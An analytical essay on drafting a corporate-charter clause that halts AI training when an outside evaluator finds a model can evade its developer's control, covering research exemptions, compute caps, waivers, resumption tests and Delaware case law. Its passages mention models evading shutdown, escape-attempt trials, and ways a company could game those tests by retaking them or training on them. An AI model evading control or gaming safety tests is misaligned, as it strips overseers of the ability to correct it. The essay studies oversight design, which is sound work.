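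Judging research by its likely result would also be harder for AI than for viruses. A charter could exempt training that "is not reasonably anticipated to increase a model's general capabilities", but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI system will be able to do before training it. The clause would therefore also have to require the company to test the model during training and stop if it became more capable than its predecessors. That would suit experiments like those in the August study, which aimed to leave general ability roughly unchanged, but it would rule out training a better automated researcher.

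### Listing what researchers may do

A drafter could instead list exempt activities, such as training a model to stop deceiving its users or training one to misbehave so that researchers can study it. A judge can check what a team did more easily than why it did it. But the list will go out of date. Safety researchers may invent methods that aren't on it, and a listed method may turn out to be very effective at making models more capable.

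The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computing needed to train it, as well as research into better AI chips. It permits research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, but has no general exemption for safety research. Researchers could continue studying existing models, but the treaty would restrict work on a safety technique that also made training much more efficient, whatever the researchers' intentions. New alignment methods would face another obstacle, because training runs above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on an approved list.

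The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a blunter proposal that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not become law. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the act would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as in the specimen, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules.

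The bill would also ban outright the development or possession of any system with one of six "precursor" traits. The first, according to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is the ability to automate AI research and development or greatly speed it up. Agents that outperform experienced people at alignment research arguably have this trait, so the ban could deprive safety researchers of a tool they would want during the pause.

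*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, mentions no exemption for safety research. It does say that a new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands. Removing a capability may require training, so the sponsors seem to expect some training under government supervision. But a company could not safely assume that research it had started on its own would also be allowed.

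### A cap on computing

A drafter can avoid most arguments about purposes and activities by limiting how much computing a safety run may use. Suppose the exemption covers safety research using up to 5% of the computing in the company's largest run before the halt. If that run took 10^27 operations, the cap would be 5 × 10^25, or five times the specimen's threshold.

The cap stays the same during the halt, but training methods improve, so the company can do more with it each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They used test results to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and assumed that

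capability = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is the computing used in training, *k* measures how much extra computing helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

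Let *C* be the computing in the largest run before the halt. The cap is *C*/20. After *t* years, a run at the cap is worth (*C*/20) × 6^*t* of computing used with the methods available when the halt began. It matches the old run when

6^*t* = 20, so *t* = ln 20 / ln 6 ≈ 1.67 years

or about 20 months. The company could then train a new model as capable as its best one from before the halt, and could train better ones after that, without ever exceeding 5%.

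The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, mostly because the three Llama families imply different values of *k*. The table shows how long the cap would last at several rates. It also shows a 1% cap, which lasts longer but not five times as long.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Basis for the figure | Time to match the old run at 5% | Time at 1% |
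|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Historical trend used by Scher and colleagues | 33 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 20 months | 31 months |
| 9-fold | Their estimate for models with the best training methods | 16 months | 25 months |
| 50-fold | Top of their main range | 9 months | 14 months |

The calculation assumes that methods keep improving at a steady rate and that the halted company can use the improvements, either because others publish them or its own researchers find them in small experiments. The rate may have risen since. Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. If efficiency gains have sped up by the same factor, a 5% cap would last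 only about ten months. The calculation also assumes that improvements help small runs as much as large ones. Ho and colleagues made this assumption because they lacked the data to test it.

The table leaves out distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, because the computing in their final training run understates the total that went into them. A halted company could use its existing frontier model to teach a smaller one. Unless the cap also counts the teacher's computing, the company could catch up sooner than the table suggests.

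The biggest assumption is that the cap counts all the training a model has received. If it counts only new training, the company can use the whole 5% to improve its existing frontier model, which might surpass its old capabilities within weeks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that experts disagree about whether such limits should count only pre-training, the initial and usually largest stage, or later training too.

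If the cap instead counts all the computing ever used to train a model, researchers could not train the company's largest model at all, even to test a method for controlling it, because that model has already used twenty times the cap. A drafter therefore needs one limit on the total computing used to train any new model and a much smaller limit on further training of an existing one. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues allows up to 10^24 operations for new models but only 10^23 for further training of older ones.

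The charter could also shrink the cap over time. Cutting it by about 14% a month would offset a sixfold yearly improvement, but the cap will become too loose or too tight if that estimate is wrong. The specimen's own threshold has the same weakness as a fixed cap. A company whose largest run took 2 × 10^26 operations could match it with 10^25 after the same 20 months, without needing an exemption.

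Research outside the largest runs is important in other models of AI progress too. Lifland reports an AI Futures Project projection that delaying a pre-training run by six weeks, while other research and development continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this projection is slightly too low. The result gives Scher and colleagues a good reason to restrict research as well as computing. But in a charter, a broad ban on research could also stop work that the company needs to end the halt.

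### Approval before the run

The remaining option is to require an outsider's approval for each safety run. The draft treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions, even above the main limit on computing, for "safety evaluations" and other activities that its director considers safe. The United States and China could each veto these exceptions. Anyone who exceeded the limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This reverses the usual purpose test, because a developer who skipped the approval process could not rely on good intentions afterwards.

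The whaling commission had a weaker arrangement. Governments had to submit proposed research permits to its scientific committee, but the committee could only comment on them, so Japan could issue permits despite its objections. Paragraph 4 of the specimen would already give the final decision to the Evaluator, which is well qualified to assess an experiment.

The Evaluator still needs specific criteria. The charter should require it to decide whether researchers could answer their question with an existing or smaller model, and whether the run stays within the computing limits. If the only test is whether a run is "for safety research", an honest evaluator might approve a new flagship model because it would make an excellent alignment researcher. If the company wants to train a stronger model to do the research, the Evaluator should have to refuse until the halt is over.

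## Rival conduct, waivers, resumption tests and amendments

Narrow exceptions do little good if a company can easily lift the halt on its own. Under paragraph 5 of the specimen, a halt ends only when the Evaluator certifies that the company can control its model. A company negotiating such a clause would probably ask for more ways to end the halt, perhaps when a competitor pulls ahead or when its own board approves. Even if it gets neither, it can still try to amend the charter.

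### What AI companies say about their rivals

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, Anthropic used to promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in the February 2026 version, which describes delaying development if the company's leaders believe both that Anthropic leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

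The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases an exception on what a rival has done, not on who is ahead. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

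The most recent proposals from Anthropic's chief executive depend on joint action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposes three steps, and Anthropic has committed to only the first, admitting outside evaluators, on its own. The second, limits on the rate of unchecked progress, requires companies in democratic countries to act together, and the third requires governments to negotiate with authoritarian states. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles for legislation in Amodei's follow-up essay, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

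All of these are policies or proposals. In a charter, similar words would bind the directors, but some would bind them to very little.

### The same conditions in a charter

A drafter who borrowed Anthropic's condition might write, "A halt applies only while the corporation leads the industry in AI capability." The halt would then stop applying whenever a rival took the lead. One developer may be ahead in programming and another in biology, so a company that wanted to train could nearly always find a measure on which it trailed.

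Somebody also has to judge who is ahead. If the clause leaves this to the board, a stockholder must prove that the directors did not believe they were behind. Advertisements calling the company's model the best in the world might help. If the clause names nobody, a judge will hear experts from both sides, but neither they nor the Evaluator could test models that rivals have not released. Amodei wants governments to make every frontier company admit outside evaluators. A body working inside several companies could compare their models, but the companies would surely insist that it keep its findings confidential.

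A condition modelled on OpenAI's framework is more precise: "A halt ends if another developer releases a model with the same dangerous capability and weaker safeguards." A release is a public event with a date. Comparing safeguards is harder because developers keep many details private, but a court could at least require the company to produce evidence.

The reasoning behind this condition suits triggers about misuse better than triggers about loss of control. If a rival's model already explains to anyone how to build a biological weapon, a second model that does the same adds less danger than the first did. But the specimen's trigger is a model that can evade the company's control, and such a model is no less dangerous because a rival has already lost control of another. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take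 over the entire internet, and that danger would be no smaller if two companies had created such agents. A drafter who wants a rival-release condition should therefore confine it to triggers about misuse.

The weakest version would be "A halt begins when the other major developers have agreed to halt." If three companies adopt this clause and all are training when the danger sign appears, each can wait for the other two without violating its charter. They may also be unable to agree to halt without legal trouble. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

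A serious argument for conditions like these is that a company that halts alone may only change who builds the dangerous model. Amodei thinks coordinated pacing would gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. Many people who favour a halt would accept this argument, but it proves less than companies tend to claim. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei himself admits a company can pull the industry towards better practices from second place or a tie for first, so losing the lead would not end its influence.

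A charter can also use rivals' conduct to create an obligation. It could name the competitors and provide that the halt clause binds the company from the day the Evaluator certifies that each of them has adopted an equivalent clause. No company would then have to bind itself before its rivals, and the Evaluator would decide whether the condition was met instead of the board.

### Waivers

Adding "unless the board otherwise approves" to the end of paragraph 2 turns the ban into an approval procedure, even though the sentence still reads like a ban. The board of an AI company probably discusses its largest training runs anyway, so the clause adds little beyond a formal vote.

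A waiver clause is looser than any of the exceptions that depend on the board's good faith. Those exceptions require the directors at least to believe something specific, such as that a run is necessary to repair a flaw, and a waiver clause does not. The directors still owe their fiduciary duties, but a stockholder has no stated condition to test the decision against.

A board waiver may also need the approval of fewer people than a reader expects. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company's charter after a September 2026 amendment, before the public offering. The board had seven seats, one of them vacant, and the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Three directors, including Amodei, the chief executive, could therefore have outvoted the other three on a waiver. A clause could require a unanimous vote or the approval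 of every independent director. This would make waivers rarer, but the people the clause restrains would still decide whether to lift it.

A waiver works differently when an outsider holds the power to grant it. *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* (Laster, 2024) describes an agreement that gave two private equity firms, Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo, this kind of power over the software company N-able. Without their written consent, N-able could not borrow more than $300 million, buy assets worth more than $150 million, replace its chief executive or file for bankruptcy. The firms kept this right as long as they together held at least 30% of the stock. Laster held many of the agreement's terms invalid, but a similar consent right in a charter would have a much stronger legal basis.

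Under N-able's agreement, if one of the firms withdrew from a decision because of a conflict, N-able no longer needed that firm's consent. A stop clause should instead keep training forbidden when the outsider can't act. The agreement also covered "the Company or any of its Subsidiaries". The specimen restricts only "the corporation", so a company could try to get around it by having a subsidiary do the training.

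If the charter contains no waiver clause, the board cannot create one by contract. Section 122(18), which took effect just after *Seavitt*, makes a company's promise to its stockholders unenforceable to the extent that it conflicts with the charter. An investor who had been promised uninterrupted training could not enforce that promise during a halt.

### Tests for resuming training

A halt needs some way to end, and companies would prefer wording such as "until the board is satisfied that the risks have been mitigated". Mitigating a risk only means making it less severe, so the company could install a new monitoring tool and resume training the next day. "Satisfied" describes a state of mind, so a judge would ask only whether the directors really were satisfied. Deleting the reference to the board would help, because a court could then decide whether the company had reduced the risks, but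 the clause would still not specify how much reduction is required.

A resumption test is also weak if the corporation can meet it by producing a document, as with "until the corporation adopts a safety plan". The American pause on gain-of-function research ended this way, with a new review framework, whether or not the experiments had become any safer.

Amodei's essay comes closer to a real test. He wants companies to take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. This is clearly better than relying on a board's own judgment, but an evaluator can't easily refuse to confirm that a company took adequate time unless somebody has defined "adequate".

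A drafter could define the finding as a number: "A halt ends when the Evaluator certifies that the model made no attempt to evade control in 3,000 trials of the Evaluator's design." If a model tries to escape in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them without an attempt is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that makes an attempt once in every thousand trials has about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of making none in 3,000 trials, so it would nearly always fail. One attempt in a thousand may still be too often. If customers used the model ten million times a day and it behaved as it did in the trials, it would make about ten thousand attempts daily. The drafter has to choose the number before a halt begins, when no billion-dollar training run is waiting on it.

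A company could pass this test simply by retaking it. If it may reapply after every failure, its chance of passing at least once in twenty applications is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, even if it never improves the model. The charter should make the Evaluator count all the trials together, or require the company to show what it has changed. The company might also train the model on the trials, so that the model learns to pass them without becoming safer. To prevent this, the Evaluator would have to keep the trials secret and replace them.

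The specimen's test, that the company "can reliably control" the model, is vaguer than a numerical one but harder to game, because the Evaluator may refuse a certificate if it distrusts a clean result. However, the company has to guess what will be enough. Requiring both tests is probably best, with the number as a minimum and the Evaluator's judgment as a further condition.

Under the specimen, the halt continues if the Evaluator does nothing. A company might propose that the halt end after ninety days unless the Evaluator renews it. This would protect the company from a slow evaluator, but the halt would also end if the Evaluator missed the deadline because it was short of staff or afraid of being sued. Requiring the Evaluator to give a reasoned answer to the company's application by a deadline would address the delay without lifting the halt automatically.

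### The ordinary route to an amendment

Stockholders and directors can always try to remove the clause. Under Section 242 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the board first approves the amendment and recommends it, and the stockholders then vote. Laster stresses that the steps must come in that order. A majority of the votes that could be cast is usually enough, and the amendment takes effect once the company files it with the state.

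Directors who propose to delete a stop clause during a halt do not breach the clause as long as they keep the halt in place until the amendment takes effect. This kind of override has merits, because the investors who accepted the restriction decide whether to keep it, and a listed company has to ask them in public, which takes weeks or months. But the people the model endangers have no vote, and a majority of stockholders may want the halt to end for the same reasons the directors do.

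A drafter can make the stop clause harder to amend. Delaware lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does, and section 242 then prevents a smaller vote from removing that requirement. If the charter requires 80% of the votes to change the stop clause, holders of 51% cannot first repeal the 80% rule. The charter could also require the consent of a special class of stock held by someone with no financial stake.

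A supermajority requirement for amending the stop clause should also mention mergers, because a company can replace its charter by merging into another company with a different one. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Avatex planned to merge into a subsidiary whose charter omitted the special rights of Avatex's preferred stockholders. Those stockholders had a right to vote on changes that harmed them, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", and the Delaware Supreme Court held that these words gave them a vote on the merger. Without similar words, a merger that needs only a majority vote might remove a stop clause that takes an 80% vote to amend.

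### Policies "as amended from time to time"

A board can also weaken a halt by rewriting a policy that the charter refers to. Suppose paragraph 3 contained this sentence: "Paragraph 2 does not apply to training that complies with the corporation's Safety Policy, as amended from time to time." When the company adopts the charter, its Safety Policy might forbid training any model that can escape. A year later, during a halt, the board could rewrite the policy to allow training with "enhanced monitoring". The halted run would then be exempt, without a charter amendment or a stockholder vote.

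*Seavitt* is the best authority against this. In July 2021 the software company SolarWinds spun off N-able. Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo, which controlled SolarWinds, put most of their special rights in a private stockholders' agreement instead of N-able's charter. A few charter provisions were expressly "subject to" that agreement. When a stockholder challenged the agreement, N-able argued that these words brought the whole agreement into the charter, where section 141(a) allows limits on the board.

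No court had ruled on whether a charter can incorporate a private contract, and Laster held that it cannot. He compared a charter to a statute, because both depend on the power of the state, and noted that a legislature can't write private agreements into its laws. A company must also file its charter publicly so that anyone can read what it permits. And if a charter incorporated a private agreement, the parties could in effect amend the charter by rewriting the agreement, which would deprive the other stockholders of their vote. The parties to N-able's agreement amended it in December 2021, less than five months after the spin-off, and their changes included the sentence introducing the list of actions that needed the investors' consent.

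The reasoning fits a safety policy rather well. If the board can rewrite the policy, it can change the halt without a shareholder vote, and the policy may not be public.

But Delaware allows charter provisions to depend on outside facts, and the statute's definition of a fact includes an action by the corporation itself. The company could reasonably argue that adopting a new policy is such an action, and that the charter refers to the policy as a fact without importing its text. Laster distinguished "facts ascertainable" outside the charter, which the statute permits, from "agreements ascertainable", which it does not mention, and a policy that one board adopts for itself is not quite an agreement. The stockholder probably has the better argument if the policy contains the actual rules for when training may continue, but no court has decided the point.

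If a judge refuses to give effect to the policy, the result also depends on which part of the clause refers to it. Losing an exception makes the halt stricter, but losing the definition of the trigger, such as which models count as "critical", could leave the halt with no way to begin. A drafter should therefore define both the exception and the trigger in full in the charter. If technical details need to change, the charter can let the Evaluator update them, since a finding by an outside body is the sort of fact the statute plainly allows.

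### Who could change Anthropic's charter

Anthropic's governance shows how much these votes depend on who owns which shares. The company has no stop clause, but if it adopted one, the arrangements in its October 2026 prospectus would determine who could remove it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of stock.

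| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, whatever the number of other shares |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |
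| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

Deleting an ordinary stop clause would start with the board. The trust elects most of the directors but does not instruct them. If the board recommended the deletion, the founders' single Class F share would normally carry the vote. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote that share, so four founders are enough. Unless the clause required a larger vote, they could then remove it even if every public investor objected.

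The founders could not do this alone, because the board has to act first. Likewise, directors chosen by the trust could not add a stop clause without the founders' votes. If the founders do not reach a majority, their votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide the outcome.

These arrangements can also change. The Class F share lapses after ninety days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at Anthropic. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace the directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but doubts that it is an AI safety body. Its current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

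A drafter might still want to require the trust's consent to amend a stop clause. That requirement would protect the clause only as long as the trust kept its power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. In September, before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan for employee stock that would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees may be a useful check on the founders, and many joined Anthropic because of its mission. But they also tend to own shares that would lose value in a long halt.

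The older thresholds no longer apply. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. According to loops, earlier charters also required either 61% of the directors or one particular investor-backed director to approve certain matters listed in a secret agreement. The September 2026 version dropped that rule. It allowed the trust's stock to be converted into ordinary shares only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any means of overriding the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

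Anthropic has also planned for the trust's stock to pass to someone who does not share its mission. The prospectus says the aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That purpose allows them to continue a training run, so it would not replace a stop clause that new owners had voted to delete.

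### When the trigger was a mistake

People who want generous overrides are often thinking of false alarms, which may be common. Suppose that one new model in a hundred can evade its developer's control, and that the Evaluator's test detects 90% of those models but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 50 of the 990 safe ones, so only about 15% of the halts would be justified. These figures are invented, but a high share of false alarms is typical of tests for rare dangers.

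A long, unnecessary halt does harm. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. One company's halt would delay such progress much less than an industry-wide halt, because other companies would continue, but some patients might still be harmed. The company could also lose the researchers it needs to make its models safe. Companies will be reluctant to adopt a clause that can prevent them from ending an unnecessary halt.

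Amodei's view of pauses supports ending a halt once researchers finish the work it was meant to allow. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment. The company would gain no such benefit from waiting after a false alarm.

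The board does not need to waive halts to deal with false alarms, because a second test would identify them better. If this test were independent of the first and equally accurate, it would again flag about 8 of the 9 dangerous models but only 2 or 3 of the 50 safe ones, so more than three-quarters of the remaining halts would be justified. The board has strong reasons to hope that every alarm is false, and it has no comparable way to tell which ones are.

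The specimen handles false alarms badly. Even if the Evaluator discovers that a software bug caused the alarm, paragraph 5 keeps the halt in force until the company proves that it can reliably control the model. A drafter could correct this by adding one sentence: "The Evaluator shall repeat its test within thirty days if the corporation asks, using staff who took no part in the first, and shall withdraw its certificate if it finds that the certificate rested on an error." If the Evaluator repeats the test and still refuses to withdraw a finding that almost everyone else considers wrong, the company can put an amendment to its stockholders.

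## Conditions that keep an exception narrow

A drafter can limit any exception with the same few devices: a closed list of permitted training, a cap on its size, an expiry date, a decision-maker outside management, advance written notice, a burden of proof on the company, and a named party who can sue. Each blocks a particular abuse but will sometimes stop an honest company from doing something useful.

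### A closed list, a cap and an expiry date

An exception is narrower when it has a closed list of permitted purposes. If it covers "security repairs and other similar purposes", the company can argue that its next training run is similar.

A dispute at Goosehead Insurance shows how much a catch-all phrase can matter. The founders had a contract with the company that required their approval before it could hire or dismiss its senior officers, set their pay, or make "other significant decisions" about them. In September 2022 the company appointed the founders' thirty-year-old son as chief financial officer. Its share price fell more than 21% in a day, and a stockholder sued soon afterwards. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, approved a settlement that removed both hiring and "other significant decisions" from the list. Removing hiring alone would have achieved little,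 because the catch-all would still have covered the choice of a chief financial officer.

The same settlement used looser wording for new lines of business. The company no longer needs the founders' approval for a business "similar, ancillary, complementary or related to" its existing one, which covers most businesses an insurance company would want to try. If a stop clause exempted training "ancillary or related to" a security repair, the company could build the repair into its next flagship model and train the whole model under the exception.

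A closed list of exceptions also excludes good reasons nobody thought of, such as the need to retrain a hospital model that recommends dangerous doses.

A cap on exempt training limits the damage when somebody applies the exception wrongly. The cap should apply to the total during a halt, not to each run, or the company could split one large run into many small ones and label them repairs. But the drafter has to set the cap years in advance, and fixing a serious flaw may take more training than it allows.

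An expiry date prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent, and the ThoughtWorks litigation suggests that a court would enforce one. It should be a calendar date. Goosehead's founders and other early owners kept their approval rights for as long as they held 10% of the stock, so they could sell most of their shares and still control the company's main decisions. An exception that lasts "until the repair is complete" could also last too long, because the company's engineers decide when they have finished. A fixed date may arrive before a real repair is finished, and the company then has to stop or apply again.

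### The independent committee in Wagner v. BRP

Some companies would accept an outside check on management but want their own independent directors to provide it. The Court of Chancery examined such an arrangement at BRP Group, another insurance business.

When BRP sold shares to the public in 2019, its founder, Lowry Baldwin, wanted to sell most of his stake and keep control. The resulting contract, described in *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc* (Laster, 2024), required Baldwin's prior written approval for twelve kinds of action, including large acquisitions, charter amendments and any significant decision about senior officers. Baldwin's son was the chief executive, so the board could not replace him unless his father agreed. By the time a stockholder, Ruby Wagner, sued in February 2023, Baldwin and the other early owners had reduced their voting power from about 70% to 23%.

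Three months later, BRP and Baldwin's holding company added an override. Baldwin would have to consent to anything that a committee of all the independent directors determined "in good faith" to be in the best interests of the company and its stockholders. The committee could act only if every member attended and voted in favour.

Laster held that the three approval rights Wagner had challenged violated section 141(a) as first written, but that the override cured that violation. Two of the three remained invalid under other sections. If the override had referred only to the company's "best interests", Baldwin could have argued in court about what those interests were. The words "in good faith" prevented that, and the committee did not need approval from a law firm or any other outsider. In practice, Laster wrote, the committee could "exercise its discretion freely".

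Laster also considered the voting rules. BRP had eleven directors. Six made a quorum and four made a majority of six, so any of 330 groups of four could ordinarily have approved an action. The override required the votes of all eight independent directors, so only one group could use it, and any member could block it by voting no, abstaining or not attending. Laster acknowledged that this makes a big difference in the real world. But he read CA v. AFSCME as separating rules about how directors decide from rules about what they decide, and held that the voting rules did not violate section 141(a).

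In *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because, after *Moelis*, Wagner conceded that her challenge had come too late. The justices did not discuss the committee, so Laster's reasoning about it is now useful analysis by an experienced judge but not binding precedent.

A similar override in a stop clause might read, "A halt ends if all the independent directors determine in good faith that resuming training is in the corporation's best interests." On Laster's reasoning, almost nothing restrains the directors once they agree. BRP needed to give its board that freedom because its restrictions were in a contract. Section 141(a) allows a charter to restrict the board, so a stop clause in a charter does not need this override to be lawful.

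Requiring unanimity still has some value, because one director who is frightened by the test results can keep the halt in place even if the other seven want to finish a billion-dollar run. But the other directors may be able to change who votes. BRP's bylaw defined an independent director as one "who the Board determines" to meet the stock exchange's standards and to have no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. A board could decide that its one dissenter has such a relationship. The committee also consisted of whichever independent directors were in office, so if resignations left only two, their two votes would be enough.

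OpenAI has a similar weakness. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objects that the PBC's board decides which of its own members are independent, and that OpenAI calls some directors independent even though they have dealings with it through other entities. A drafter who uses a committee should therefore set a minimum number of members and define independence by facts a court can check, such as owning no stock or options in the company.

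An outside body like the Evaluator is a stronger safeguard because the directors do not sit on it. But it takes over part of running the company without bearing the commercial consequences. Laster quoted the law professor Stephen Bainbridge's remark that "the power to review is the power to decide". An outsider with that much power should decide a specific question, such as whether a smaller run could repair the flaw, rather than whether the training is a good idea.

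### Notice and proof

Requiring written notice before training begins stops a company from training a model first and defending the decision once the model exists. This works only if the company cannot waive the requirement itself.

Under the Goosehead settlement, the board may act without the founders' approval if it "reasonably" determines that its fiduciary duties require it. The board must first give the founders reasonable notice and a chance to speak at a board meeting, but this safeguard is subject to the same exception, so the board can skip it if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require otherwise. Laster thought the founders could still challenge the board's reasonableness in court, which is some protection. But a halted AI company with a rival ahead of it would find reasons to skip the notice. A stop clause should require notice without exception, and courts do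 enforce such requirements, as they did against Martin Marietta.

The person who receives the notice also has to understand it. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general of California and Delaware 21 days before any transaction that narrows its nonprofit's rights over the PBC. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general may hire experts to assess the transaction at OpenAI's expense. Whoever receives notice of a training run needs the same help, because a lawyer would learn very little from a letter announcing "adversarial fine-tuning of the production checkpoint".

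Three weeks is a long wait if criminals are already exploiting the flaw, and the company might have to take the product offline in the meantime. Public notice could also help other criminals find the flaw, so the company should send the notice in confidence to the Evaluator and to whoever can sue, and publish it after the repair. The notice should state the size of the run and which exception the company relies on. Otherwise the company may start a run as a security repair and call it safety research once someone questions it.

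If the company bears the burden of proof, gaps in its files count against it. An honest company with poor records may lose, and it may have to show a judge the details of a flaw it would rather keep secret. How hard the burden is to meet depends on what the company must prove. If an exception depends on a committee's good faith, the company can usually meet the burden by producing the meeting minutes. If it depends on whether a training run was necessary, the company needs evidence from engineers, whom the other side can cross-examine.

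### Who can enforce the clause

Any stockholder can ask a court to enforce the charter, but most have little reason to, because a halt costs them money. Law firms often make up for this by bringing cases in return for a share of any benefit. The lawyers in the Goosehead case reported 557 hours of work. Laster awarded them $950,000, of which they could pay their stockholder client $5,000.

Lawyers who work for a fee also tend to settle. Goosehead's founders, for example, kept their approval rights over mergers, large share issues and charter amendments. In a suit over a stop clause, the company might offer better safety reports and a fee for the lawyers while the training run continued. A judge must approve a class settlement, but asks whether it falls within a reasonable range for the stockholders, who may profit greatly from the training.

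The two attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's undertakings, and can also act if the nonprofit's directors, for commercial reasons, fail to halt a dangerous release. They have this power because a charity controls the company. Not For Private Gain points out that under OpenAI's original plan, which would have ended that control, only shareholders could have acted if the PBC grossly disregarded the mission. A stop clause at a developer with no charitable parent would be in much the same position.

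Official supervision doesn't make every promise binding, either. In its 2018 mission statement, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. The attorneys general made the PBC adopt the statement as its principles. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise doesn't legally bind the PBC because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

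The charter should therefore name someone whose job is to enforce the halt. Because a charter is a contract among the company and its stockholders, a judge might hold that an outsider named in it has no right to sue. The company can avoid that problem by issuing one special share to a body such as a safety foundation (the Guardian). The share would pay no dividend but would carry the right to enforce the stop clause. In the BRP case, Laster thought Baldwin "highly likely" to get an injunction if the company acted without his approval. The Guardian would have a firmer legal basis than Baldwin did because its rights would be in the charter.

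The company could instead give the Guardian its rights in a contract under section 122(18), which the Delaware General Assembly added in 2024. Under *SB313*, a company that breaks such a contract is "subject to the remedies available under the law governing the contract." But *Delaware Amendments* (2024), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, reports that Jim An, a lecturer at Stanford Law School, has doubts about those remedies. If a company appointed a chief executive over the objection of someone with a contractual veto, the veto holder might be unable to get an order enforcing it, and perhaps could not get damages either. The special share is the better choice because the contract remedies are so uncertain.

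The Guardian also needs money. BRP agreed to pay the legal costs of Baldwin and the other early owners in any dispute over their rights, and a stop clause could require the company to do the same for the Guardian. The company would then pay for both sides of every lawsuit, including foolish ones. The Guardian might also come under the company's influence, so the charter should forbid the Guardian from accepting a settlement that lets prohibited training continue.

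### How exceptions combine

When terms conflict, exceptions usually override a halt that is "subject to" them, while a halt that applies "notwithstanding" another term prevails over that term.

Careless wording can undo a halt clause. If the clause begins "Subject to the other provisions of this charter", the company could argue that the halt yields to another article, common in charters, that lets the board exercise all the corporation's powers. Delaware's legislature dealt with a similar problem when it wrote section 122(18), which lets companies accept restrictions in contracts with stockholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a), as Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* explains. For most purposes, those restrictions must be consistent with the charter, so the bill adds that a restriction does not conflict with the charter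 merely because the charter empowers the board to take the restricted action. A halt clause could include the same sentence.

The word "notwithstanding" cannot make a document override the law that governs it. BRP's bylaw set its committee's voting rules "notwithstanding anything to the contrary in the General Corporation Law", but Laster upheld the unanimity and attendance rules because the statute itself lets bylaws require more than a majority. A valid federal order would still override a charter halt imposed "notwithstanding any law". If both the halt and an exception apply "notwithstanding any other provision", a judge has to guess which one the drafter meant to prevail, so it is safer to include a sentence ranking the terms.

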